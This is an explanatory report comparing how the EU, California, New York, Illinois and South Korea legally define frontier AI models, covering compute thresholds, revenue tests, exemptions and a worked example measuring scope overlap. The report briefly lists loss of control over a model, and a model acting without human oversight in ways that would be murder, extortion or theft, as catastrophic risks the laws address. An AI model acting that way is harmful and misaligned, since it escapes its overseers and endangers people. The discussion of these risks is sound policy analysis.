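# Aligning legal definitions of frontier AI models across jurisdictions without binding common rules

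## What a legal definition of a frontier model does, and why jurisdictions might want the same one

In law, a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Several jurisdictions place special duties on the companies that develop such models, and each defines them in its own statute. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses the term "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. The categories overlap but are not identical, and no common rule requires the legislatures to align them.

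A statute that regulates frontier models needs to define them because the ordinary phrase leaves it mostly unclear which models are covered. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that nobody can enforce or obey a rule about a type of product without some way to tell whether a given product belongs to it. When the scope is unclear, some companies do more than the law requires, out of caution, and others break it unintentionally. The public also suffers, from weaker protection and more litigation.

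### Foundation models, training compute and AI systems

Frontier models are the most capable foundation models. Developers train a foundation model on broad data, and it can then be used for many tasks, from drafting letters to writing software. The EU's AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model", which the European Commission, quoting the Act, describes as one that "displays significant generality" and competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, lists seven models at the frontier in May 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4. Such lists go out of date quickly, which is one difficulty in defining frontier models by statute.

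Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that turn an input into an output, through an enormous amount of arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Sexton compares measuring it to counting how many times the beads move on an abacus. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that a developer needs roughly 10^23 FLOP to train a model with one billion parameters on a large data set. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is 100 times that amount (10^25 FLOP), and the thresholds in California and New York are 1,000 times that amount (10^26 FLOP).

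Legislators like to define frontier models by training compute because developers can measure it and can estimate it before a training run begins, so a company learns early whether a law will cover its model. More compute also tends to produce a more capable model. However, *Legal Considerations* explains that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Better algorithms can produce a highly capable model with less compute than the legal threshold.

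An AI model is also different from an AI system. Recital 97 of the EU AI Act distinguishes the two for legal certainty. A model is an essential component of a system, and becomes part of one when a developer adds further components such as a user interface. ChatGPT is a system in this sense, and the frontier laws address the model behind it. The difference matters for AI agents, which operate software and carry out tasks by themselves. Sexton warns that rules for models will not cover agentic products such as OpenAI Codex. The European Commission says that under the AI Act, an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and constitute a system, so the rules for both apply. Both statements can be true, since the AI Act regulates systems as well as models, while the American frontier laws are about models. Lawyers disagree about where a model ends, and the statutes are of limited help.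 *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) found that definitions of "AI model" are sparse and often derive from definitions of "AI system".

### Definition, threshold and duty

A definition determines who or what a law covers. A threshold is a number, such as 10^26 FLOP or $500 million in revenue, above which the definition or a duty applies. A duty is something a covered company must do, such as publish a safety framework or report an incident.

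Suppose a developer with $3 billion in annual revenue trains its largest model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and sells access to it in Paris, Los Angeles and New York City. The model exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the AI Act presumes that it has the "high impact capabilities" that define the regulated category. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report incidents and provide cybersecurity. The threshold in California and New York is 10^26 FLOP, so neither state's frontier law imposes duties on the developer. A successor model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would bring duties in all three places.

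Two jurisdictions can set the same compute threshold and still cover different models. In the EU, reaching the threshold of 10^25 FLOP is sufficient but not necessary, because the Commission can also designate a model below it whose capabilities or impact it judges equivalent. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, used only a threshold of 10^26 FLOP as its interim test for general-purpose models, so it excluded any such model below that threshold, however dangerous. If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26, it could still cover models that a purely numerical test would miss.

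Some models fall between the two thresholds. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, uses estimates from the nonprofit Epoch AI to count about fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP as of May 2026, and three above 10^26 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5). (CSIS glosses FLOPs as operations "per second", but the thresholds count total operations.) Sexton, also citing Epoch, gives at least 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025, so the CSIS count looks incomplete. The three models above 10^26 include none from Anthropic or Google, which is another reason to treat that count as a minimum. Sexton also cites a projection of 357 models above 10^25 FLOP by 2030, of which 239 would be above 10^26. That would leave 118 between the thresholds, many more than today but a smaller share of all models above 10^25.

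### What differing definitions cost

The most obvious drawback of differing definitions is repeated legal work. A developer has to check the same model against each law's definition, and check again whenever one is amended. All the definitions use training compute, but California and New York also consider revenue, and the EU may consider benchmark results or the number of users. Vague definitions are expensive too. A company may have less trouble with two clear definitions that differ than with one shared definition that nobody can apply.

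Gaps between jurisdictions' rules leave the public less protected. Sexton wants American states to harmonise their requirements so that differences between their laws do not leave safety risks uncovered. European regulators would receive reports of serious incidents involving the example model at 4 × 10^25 FLOP, but California and New York would not be entitled to any under their frontier laws.

Another worry is that companies will relocate or design models to fit gaps between definitions. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* lists interoperability and regulatory arbitrage, the practice of choosing the place with the most convenient rules, among four reasons for states to take a matter to the international level. The arbitrage argument is about incentives and does not show that any developer has relocated because of a frontier-model definition. A company also gains little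 by relocating where a law applies to anyone who sells the model in its territory, as the EU's does. It can more easily keep a model just under a threshold or hold it back from one market.

An older technology law shows how a product can escape regulation because of a definition. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, also from the Institute for Law & AI, describes how the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 put royalties on digital recording devices but excluded recordings stored on computer hard drives. When record companies sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, the court held that the Act didn't cover the device because it copied files from a hard drive. Any recorder could therefore avoid the law by passing the music through a computer. New York's legislators faced a similar problem with distillation, a technique for training a small model on the outputs of a larger one.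 An earlier version of the RAISE Act named distilled models and gave them a lower threshold. CSIS observes that a small, powerful model made another way might have escaped. The final text drops the reference to distillation.

### What differing definitions offer

Differences between laws let legislatures test different approaches. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and placed duties on the operators of computing clusters. Later bills dropped the shutdown provision. Michigan's pending bill uses a different measure of size, with thresholds of more than $5 million of compute spent on the model and more than $100 million on the developer's models over the previous twelve months. CSIS regards the states as test beds and thinks Congress should use the results. It also suspects that the success of SB 53 produced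 a "lock-in effect", with other states quickly moving to its approach, which would mean fewer experiments in the future.

A definition can also fit local aims. The American bills concentrate on catastrophes such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. The EU adds societal risks, including large-scale manipulation and harm to fundamental rights. The number of people who use a model matters to a regulator worried about manipulation, and the AI Act lists it among its criteria for designation. It matters less to a regulator mainly concerned with a handful of people building a weapon.

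The third advantage of separate definitions is that they do not all fail together. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* gives an example from arms control. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbade its parties to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, which the treaty's wording did not cover. Both sides had accepted the same faulty term, and a better one came only in 1979. If every jurisdiction copied the same frontier definition, it could fail in the same way if developers learned to build dangerous models with little compute. Under today's separate definitions, the EU could still use its power to designate some of those models.

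These considerations matter more for some parts of a definition than for others. Counting FLOP involves no local values, so using different methods in different jurisdictions mostly adds cost. Which risks to cover is a political choice, and legislatures have reasons to differ on it.

### Identical law, harmonised law and recognition of equivalence

Alignment can refer to three different results. Jurisdictions can enact identical laws, with the same wording. They can harmonise their laws, bringing them closer together while keeping them separate. Or their laws can cover the same models, which may happen even when the wording differs. Identical wording can also cover different models if regulators interpret it differently.

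Under recognition of equivalence, jurisdictions keep their own legal texts, but one accepts compliance with another's requirements in place of its own, so a developer might satisfy both with a single safety framework. This reduces duplicated work but cannot close a gap in coverage. The EU would have no Californian compliance to recognise for the model at 4 × 10^25 FLOP, because California requires none. Anyone who wants recognition to work for all frontier models therefore still has to compare the definitions.

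### Soft law, binding law and the Council of Europe's convention

Binding law, such as a statute or treaty, creates obligations for the companies it covers or the states that ratify it. Soft law guides without binding, through principles, recommendations and model laws, which are draft statutes that legislatures may enact, change or ignore. It can still have considerable effects, and developers would be unwise to disregard the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models. According to *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, a briefing by the law firm Freshfields, the guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

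The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, produced what is usually described as the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024). The treaty has no category for frontier or general-purpose models and no compute threshold. Article 2 defines a single term, "artificial intelligence system", as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The treaty covers activities in the life of a system that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so the same term applies to a program that sorts welfare claims and a chatbot built on the largest model in the world. Article 3 excludes most research and development on systems that are not yet available for use.

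Even the definition that the treaty does contain was not meant to give the term a universal meaning, according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report. The drafters took the wording from a non-binding text of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), partly to harmonise terminology across instruments. The report also lists the AI instruments that the negotiators took into account. Apart from the AI Act, these are all soft law, consisting of recommendations, declarations, resolutions and a G7 set of principles with a code of conduct. The AI Act does bind the EU's member states, but the EU counts here as one jurisdiction with one definition.

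The convention is not yet in force either. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page of the Dutch government's treaty database, lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian news article, explains that signatories must already refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Entry into force would not change how frontier models are defined. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act, and so through its own definitions. The parties could later supplement the treaty, and Article 23 has them consult on doing so, but no binding international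 instrument currently defines a frontier model.

### Agreement on duties, disagreement on coverage

Legislatures have agreed much more readily about what developers should do. CSIS compared nine frameworks: six American state bills, the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the commitments that AI companies made at Seoul in 2024, and a proposal from the developer Anthropic. Four measures recur across them: writing a safety framework, publishing at least part of it, assessing the risks of the developer's models and taking steps to reduce those risks. CSIS found that the frameworks differ in scope, including which businesses carry duties, which models count, which risks matter and how much harm amounts to a catastrophe.

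CSIS attributes the agreement more to the people involved than to Europe exporting its rules. The same companies, researchers and civil-society groups took part on both sides of the Atlantic. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 in California and then chaired a working group on the EU's code. Executive Order 14110 also became a reference point for both the EU's negotiators and the American states, but the states kept its threshold of 10^26 FLOP while the EU settled on 10^25.

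The finding should be discounted somewhat. Of the nine texts, SB 1047 never became law, the Michigan and Massachusetts bills are still pending, and the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's proposal are voluntary. Several of the state bills also borrowed from one another, so their similarities are not independent evidence of agreement. And the texts agree more on which topics to cover than on what to require. Illinois requires an outside evaluation of a developer's models, while California only requires the developer to say whether one took place, and the deadlines for reporting incidents range from 24 hours to 15 days. Still, the texts overlap enough for a developer to draft one safety framework for the EU, California and New York. It would then have to work out, for each model, which of those jurisdictions requires the framework.

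## Comparing the definitions now in law, element by element

A legal definition of a frontier model has up to eight elements: the unit the law regulates (a model or a system), how general that model or system must be, the threshold, whether the threshold is a fixed rule or a presumption the developer can rebut, the developer's size, the law's territorial reach, the exemptions, and any power for an official to designate further models. It is safest to compare these elements one at a time.

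An analyst comparing two laws starts with the text in force and finds the category in each that corresponds to frontier models. The analyst then records every element for each law, noting any that are missing. For each difference, the analyst looks for a model or developer that the two laws would treat differently. If there is none, the laws differ only in wording; otherwise, the analyst asks whether the legislature intended that result.

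### Finding the current text and the right category

New York has replaced the definition of a frontier model in its RAISE Act, so commentary from December 2025 may describe the old one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, printed in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the whole December article. The original definition covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. The new definition has no cost test.

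As of October 2026, California has the only state frontier AI law in force in the US. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists it as Chapter 138 of the Statutes of 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The amended RAISE Act and the Illinois act both take effect on 1 January 2027. In the EU, the duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

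Summaries can also misstate which developers have duties under a law. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) describes SB 53 as setting requirements for developers of "foundation models" and larger "frontier models". The act defines a foundation model only to define a frontier model, and every duty it places on companies falls on frontier developers.

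Some law-firm notes make a more serious mistake about the EU by giving 10^25 FLOP as the threshold for all general-purpose models. That threshold, in Article 51 of the AI Act, applies only to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which are the upper of the Act's two tiers. The lower tier covers general-purpose AI models as defined in Article 3(63), whose providers must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, and have a copyright policy. The Commission's guidelines suggest 10^23 FLOP as an indication that a model belongs to this tier. The notes therefore wrongly imply that a chatbot model trained with 10^24 FLOP carries no duties as a general-purpose model. A comparison with the American laws needs the upper tier, because the lower one has no counterpart there.

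South Korea's AI Basic Act (or AI Framework Act) also has several categories. Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026), a Korean law firm's introduction to the act, lists high-impact, generative and high-performance AI. Whether AI counts as high-impact depends on the area in which an operator uses it. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, an English translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, includes student assessment in schools among these areas. High-performance AI, which depends on training compute, is the category to compare with frontier models.

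### The definitions side by side

| Element | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | South Korea AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in October 2026 | In force; duties since 2 August 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties start 1 January 2028 | In force since 22 January 2026; accounts of the decree conflict |
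| Unit | Model | Model, defined as a kind of system | Same as California | Model, with no definition of the term | System |
| Generality | "Significant generality" and a wide range of tasks | Broad training data, general output, adaptable to many tasks | Same as California | Same as California | None in the draft decree's test |
| Threshold | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Same as California | Same as California | At least 10^26 FLOP in the draft decree |
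| Developer's size | No effect on classification | Revenue above $500 million brings more duties | Same as California | Same as California | None in the draft decree's test |
| Territorial reach | Models on the EU market, wherever the provider is | No territorial clause | Models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in the state | No general clause; activity in the state triggers a filing duty | Includes conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users |
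| Exemptions | Models for scientific research only; research before market release | None for universities; gives way to conflicting federal contracts | Academic research at colleges in the state; the Empire AI consortium | None for universities | AI solely for national defence or security |
| Presumption or fixed rule | Presumption that the provider can rebut | Fixed rule | Fixed rule | Fixed rule | Compute plus ministerial criteria in the draft decree |
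| Power to designate | Commission may designate models under Annex XIII | None | None in the definitions | None | Minister sets further criteria in the draft decree |

### Unit and generality

The EU and the three American states regulate models, while South Korea regulates systems. However, California and New York define a model in language that other laws use for a system. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, defines an "artificial intelligence model" as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. New York uses the same words. A lawyer could therefore argue that a chatbot's filters and user interface are part of the "model". This argument would rarely change which products are covered, because the threshold is based only on training compute.

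The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines "artificial intelligence" by reference to another state statute, the Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act, but leaves "artificial intelligence model" undefined. A court would have to work out what a model is from the rest of the text.

The choice of unit could matter more in South Korea, where the draft decree refers to the cumulative computation used to train an AI system. A product might combine two models, each trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU and the American states would test each model separately, so the EU would presume that both are in its category and the American states would cover neither. Under the Korean draft, the system would pass 10^26 FLOP if a regulator added the two figures, but the wording does not settle whether to add them.

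The EU judges a model's generality by how wide a range of tasks it can perform competently and whether developers can build it into a variety of other products. The American states require that a developer trained the model on a broad data set, that the model is "designed for generality of output" and that it is adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Large language models pass both tests easily. A model designed for one purpose that turned out to be good at many could pass the EU's test and fail the American one, though no regulator appears to have faced such a case.

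The Commission's guidelines make the European test more concrete by treating a model as likely to be general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. These criteria are only indications. Under the guidelines, for example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, because it performs a narrow set of tasks. The American laws have no such indicator for generality, though one is less necessary at their threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

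All four laws exclude narrow models, however dangerous. A developer could use more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model that only designs proteins, and it would probably be neither a foundation model under California's law nor a general-purpose model under the EU's. The Commission could not use its designation power to cover such a model, because it may designate only general-purpose models.

### Threshold

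For now, the tenfold gap between the EU's threshold and the three American states' threshold probably explains most of the difference between the European and American lists of covered models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that analysts expect about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027.

The laws also define their compute thresholds differently. The EU counts floating-point operations, while the American states count "integer or floating-point operations", which could matter if developers moved much of their training to integer arithmetic. The EU and the states require a model to exceed the threshold, whereas the Korean draft covers a system that reaches it, a difference that would matter only for a system trained with exactly 10^26 FLOP. The American texts expressly include compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement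 learning, though how to count it is a separate problem.

The laws also differ, less obviously, in when a developer becomes subject to them. In California and New York, a frontier developer is someone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and who has used or "intends to use" enough compute, so intention brings a company within the law at the start of a training run. Illinois covers a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model using that much compute, and does not mention intention. A developer three weeks into a run that will end at 2 × 10^26 FLOP is clearly a frontier developer in California. In Illinois it could argue that no frontier model exists yet, although the word "initiates" supports the opposite reading.

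### Developer's size

The American laws identify frontier models by compute and then sort their developers by revenue. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Suppose a company with $200 million in revenue trains a model using 3 × 10^26 FLOP. In all three states it must publish a short transparency report when it releases the model, and it must report critical safety incidents. It does not have to publish a safety framework or, in Illinois, hire an independent auditor.

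The smaller company's duties are also weaker because, in all three acts, the civil penalties for failing to publish a required document or report an incident apply only to large frontier developers. The EU does not distinguish between large and smaller developers when it classifies models, so the company would have the full set of systemic-risk duties there.

The revenue test counts all revenue, wherever and however the group earns it. An affiliate is a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. A small laboratory owned by a retail group with $40 billion in revenue is therefore a large frontier developer, but it would not be one if the group held a non-controlling minority stake. A fast-growing company can also become large on 1 January without any change to its models. Illinois makes some allowance for this by starting its audit duty no earlier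 than 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large.

### Territorial reach and exemptions

The EU's rules apply to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. New York's apply to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". That would include a model trained in Virginia that a company runs only for its own staff in Manhattan. California's act has no territorial clause. Illinois has no general territorial clause, but from 2027 a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee.

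Crowell & Moring read all three American laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which in effect means every major frontier developer in the world. New York's text directly supports that reading. For California's law and most of the Illinois act, it depends on general rules about how far a state's laws extend. The result is likely to be the same in practice, because the largest developers have offices in these states or sell to people there.

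The treatment of unreleased models is a more important difference. The EU's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release on the market, so a model that a company trains and keeps for internal research can stay outside the EU's category. A provider must still notify the Commission once it knows that a model will meet the test for systemic risk. In California, the same model makes the company a frontier developer if its training compute exceeds 10^26 FLOP. A large frontier developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. New York and Illinois impose similar duties.

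New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium that gives the state's research institutions shared computing power. California and Illinois have no academic exemption, so a Californian university that trained a model above the threshold would be a frontier developer. If the model operated in New York, the university would not be exempt there either, because New York exempts only its own institutions. Few if any universities can afford training on this scale, so the exemption has little effect at present.

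Other exclusions are easy to miss because they are in the definitions. New York and Illinois define a "person" as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental organisation, which leaves out public bodies. California's SB 53 does not define the word. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, and the Illinois act has no such clause. None of these laws exempts open-source frontier models. The EU waives some documentation duties for open-source developers, unless their models have systemic risk.

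### Rebutting the EU's presumption

In the American states, a foundation model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP is a frontier model even if its developer proves that it is harmless. The EU's threshold only creates a presumption that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models.

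Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, after the model meets the test or the provider learns that it will. The provider may argue in the notification that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated, it rejects them and the model stays in the systemic-risk category.

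The European test is relative, because "the most advanced" models keep changing. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023 may have matched the best models of that year but be far behind those of 2026. Its provider could cite that gap to argue that the model no longer belongs in the category, though the word "exceptionally" suggests that such arguments will not often succeed. In California, a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP remains a frontier model, however outdated it becomes, until the legislature changes the definition.

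### Designating models below the threshold

The Commission may use its power to designate models below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts set up under the AI Act. It judges whether a model is equivalent to the most advanced ones by the criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
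- training compute, or related measures such as cost, time and energy use
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmark results, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users there have access
- the number of registered end users

A designated provider can ask the Commission to reconsider, but no sooner than six months after the decision and only for new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

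Under its criteria on users, the EU can designate a popular model for its effect on the market even if the model is not among the most capable. No state law grants a similar power. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the amended RAISE Act gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking authority, but the act's definitions do not provide for adding individual models. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year but can only recommend changes to the legislature.

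The EU can therefore add models to its category or remove them, while the American states cover whichever models meet their numerical threshold. The states' approach does let developers know earlier whether they are covered, which California's legislature evidently values. SB 53 directs the department to consider whether developers can tell before training if a definition will cover them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result.

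### South Korea's decree

The AI Basic Act leaves the compute threshold for its safety duty to a presidential decree. According to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*, Article 23(1) of the draft covered AI systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP that also met criteria published by the Minister of Science and ICT, who was to consider the state of the technology and the degree of risk.

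This second condition is lost when only the thresholds are compared. Under the draft, a system trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would be covered only if it also met the minister's criteria, whereas an American state would cover a foundation model of that size automatically. The Korean category could therefore be narrower than California's, even though the thresholds are almost the same. The Commission's designation power has the opposite effect from the minister's criteria, because it can bring in models below the EU's threshold.

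Accounts of the final decree conflict. The president signed it as Presidential Decree No. 36053 on 21 January 2026, the day before the act took effect. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*, an entry in a technology regulation database, records that the promulgated decree omits the draft's provisions on safety, transparency and several other subjects. If so, the act's safety duty is in force without a compute threshold to trigger it.

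This seems unlikely. Another Digital Policy Alert entry on the same decree describes some transitional arrangements and the repeal of earlier regulations under the decree's supplementary provisions. Both entries may rest on those closing provisions rather than on the whole decree. Shin & Kim, writing three weeks after the act took effect, also treat high-performance AI as one of the subjects it regulates. That is evidence that the category exists, but it does not confirm the number or the minister's role.

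The text has also been changing. The version of the act published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) includes an amendment promulgated on 20 January 2026. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes a proposed amendment to the decree, planned to take effect on 21 July. Its changes include support for groups who have difficulty using AI and a new procedure for public procurement. Until someone checks the Korean text of the amended decree, a comparison should attribute the 10^26 FLOP threshold and the ministerial criteria to the draft decree.

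### Jurisdictions without a frontier category, and federal proposals

China, the United Kingdom and Japan have no statutory category for frontier models. China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms if a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. These duties depend on a service's audience and possible social effects, so they can cover a service built on a small model but not a very large model used only inside a company.

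The UK relies on its existing regulators, and its AI Security Institute tests advanced models under voluntary arrangements with developers. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 defines AI-related technology broadly and sets out principles and government responsibilities, without a compute threshold or fines for developers. Most rows of the table would be empty for these countries. Any attempt at alignment there would start with deciding whether to have a legal category for frontier models at all.

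In the United States, the Great American AI Act is a draft and H.R. 9925 is a bill, so neither yet defines a frontier model in federal law. Federal legislation could still affect the state definitions, because SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. An executive order of June 2026 lets an official choose which models are covered, so developers must wait for that decision rather than check a numerical threshold, as they could under Executive Order 14110.

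### Differences of wording and differences of policy

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois law closely follows California's and New York's definitions and thresholds. Most of the remaining differences between the three texts are in wording. Software that compares the texts would flag some differences that don't change any developer's legal position. For example, New York's bill prints the threshold as "10º26", and plain-text copies of the Illinois act show "1026" because they lose the superscript. New York also includes a "business trust" in its list of persons, where Illinois has "business, trust".

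The New York and Illinois acts share a passage that looks like an error. Both penalise anyone who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without filing a disclosure statement, but neither defines that term. The legislatures probably meant a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer, but courts in the two states could interpret the identical wording differently.

Small differences in wording can also change a developer's duties. California and New York do not count making a frontier model available to another party as "deployment" if the main purpose is developing or evaluating the model. Illinois adds "researching" the model to these exempt purposes. A developer that gives historians access to an unreleased model for their studies has arguably deployed it in California, and so must publish a transparency report. It has not deployed the model in Illinois if the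 main purpose is research on the model itself.

California also uses two definitions of catastrophic risk. The one for safety frameworks covers only frontier models, but the one for whistleblower protections covers foundation models of any size. California therefore protects employees who assess critical safety risks at a frontier developer when they warn of a catastrophic risk from one of the developer's smaller foundation models. Illinois's definition covers only frontier models, so an employee there would have to rely on another ground, such as a violation of the act or the state's general whistleblower law.

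The larger differences between the EU and the American states are policy choices. They include the level of the threshold, the right to rebut it, the Commission's power to designate, the use of revenue as a criterion and the treatment of internal models. Better drafting would not remove these differences, because a legislature would have to change its policy.

The range of risks is another such choice, and it affects the two sides' definitions differently. In the three American states, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Qualifying incidents include conduct by a model, without meaningful human oversight, that would be murder, extortion or theft if a person did it. These limits determine what developers must assess and report, but not which models count as frontier models.

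In the EU, the range of risks the law covers can affect how a model is classified. To rebut the presumption, a provider has to show that its model does not present systemic risks, which include societal harms as well as catastrophes. Evidence that the model is useless for building weapons would not settle whether it could be used for large-scale manipulation.

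## Testing whether two definitions cover the same models

An analyst needs a list of models to see how much the differences between two definitions matter, because comparing the statutes only shows where the definitions differ. Two laws that both regulate models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP will cover different models if one regulator counts only the first stage of training and the other counts every stage. Differently worded definitions can also cover the same models. The EU's "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" and California's "frontier model" are worded very differently, but both include a chatbot model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

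Scope overlap puts a number on this. It is the number of models that both definitions cover, divided by the number that at least one covers:

scope overlap = models in both categories ÷ models in at least one category

The result, called the Jaccard index, runs from 0, when the definitions have no model in common, to 1, when they cover exactly the same models. The calculation excludes models that neither definition covers, because the thousands of small models that no frontier law covers would otherwise make any two definitions look almost identical.

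### Five invented models

Suppose companies offer five general-purpose language models in both the EU and California. No provider has rebutted the EU's presumption, and the Commission has not designated any model below the threshold. Model C's developer pre-trained it on a large body of data, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

| Model | Training compute | Developer's revenue | EU presumption applies | Frontier model in California | Large frontier developer in California |
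|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 10^25 FLOP | $2 billion | Yes | No | No |
| B | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | $90 million | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | 8 × 10^25 FLOP in pre-training, 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning | $2 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D | 5 × 10^24 FLOP, by distillation | $2 billion | No | No | No |
| E | 3 × 10^26 FLOP, then 1.2 × 10^26 more by another company | $2 billion each | Yes | Yes | Yes |

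If all training counts, the EU covers A, B, C and E, and California covers B, C and E. Three models belong to both categories and four to at least one, so the scope overlap is 3/4. The two definitions differ only on A, which falls between their thresholds.

B's developer has too little revenue to be a large frontier developer. If only large developers count, only C and E remain in both groups, and the overlap with the EU falls to 2/4. The 3/4 figure applies to incident reports, which every frontier developer must make, and the 2/4 figure applies to safety frameworks, which only large ones must publish.

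Both figures assume that C's reinforcement learning counts. If only pre-training counts, C is at 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's. The overlap then drops to 2/4 for all frontier developers and to 1/4 for large ones, although neither statute has changed.

The European Commission could also change the overlap by adding or removing models. If A's provider persuaded the Commission that its model is no longer among the most advanced, the EU would cover the same models as California, and the overlap would be 1. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) make this difficult, because the provider's arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Safeguards that reduce a model's risks are not a ground for removing it. If the Commission instead designated D, the EU would cover all five models,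 and the overlap would be 3/5.

### What counts as training compute

The guidelines describe two ways to estimate training compute. A developer can work from its hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is training compute, N the number of chips, L the number of seconds they ran, H each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U the average share of that speed they achieved. With 16,000 chips, a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and 40% utilisation, a developer would reach model A's 4 × 10^25 FLOP in about 72 days.

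For many large language models, a developer can instead work from the model's design:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

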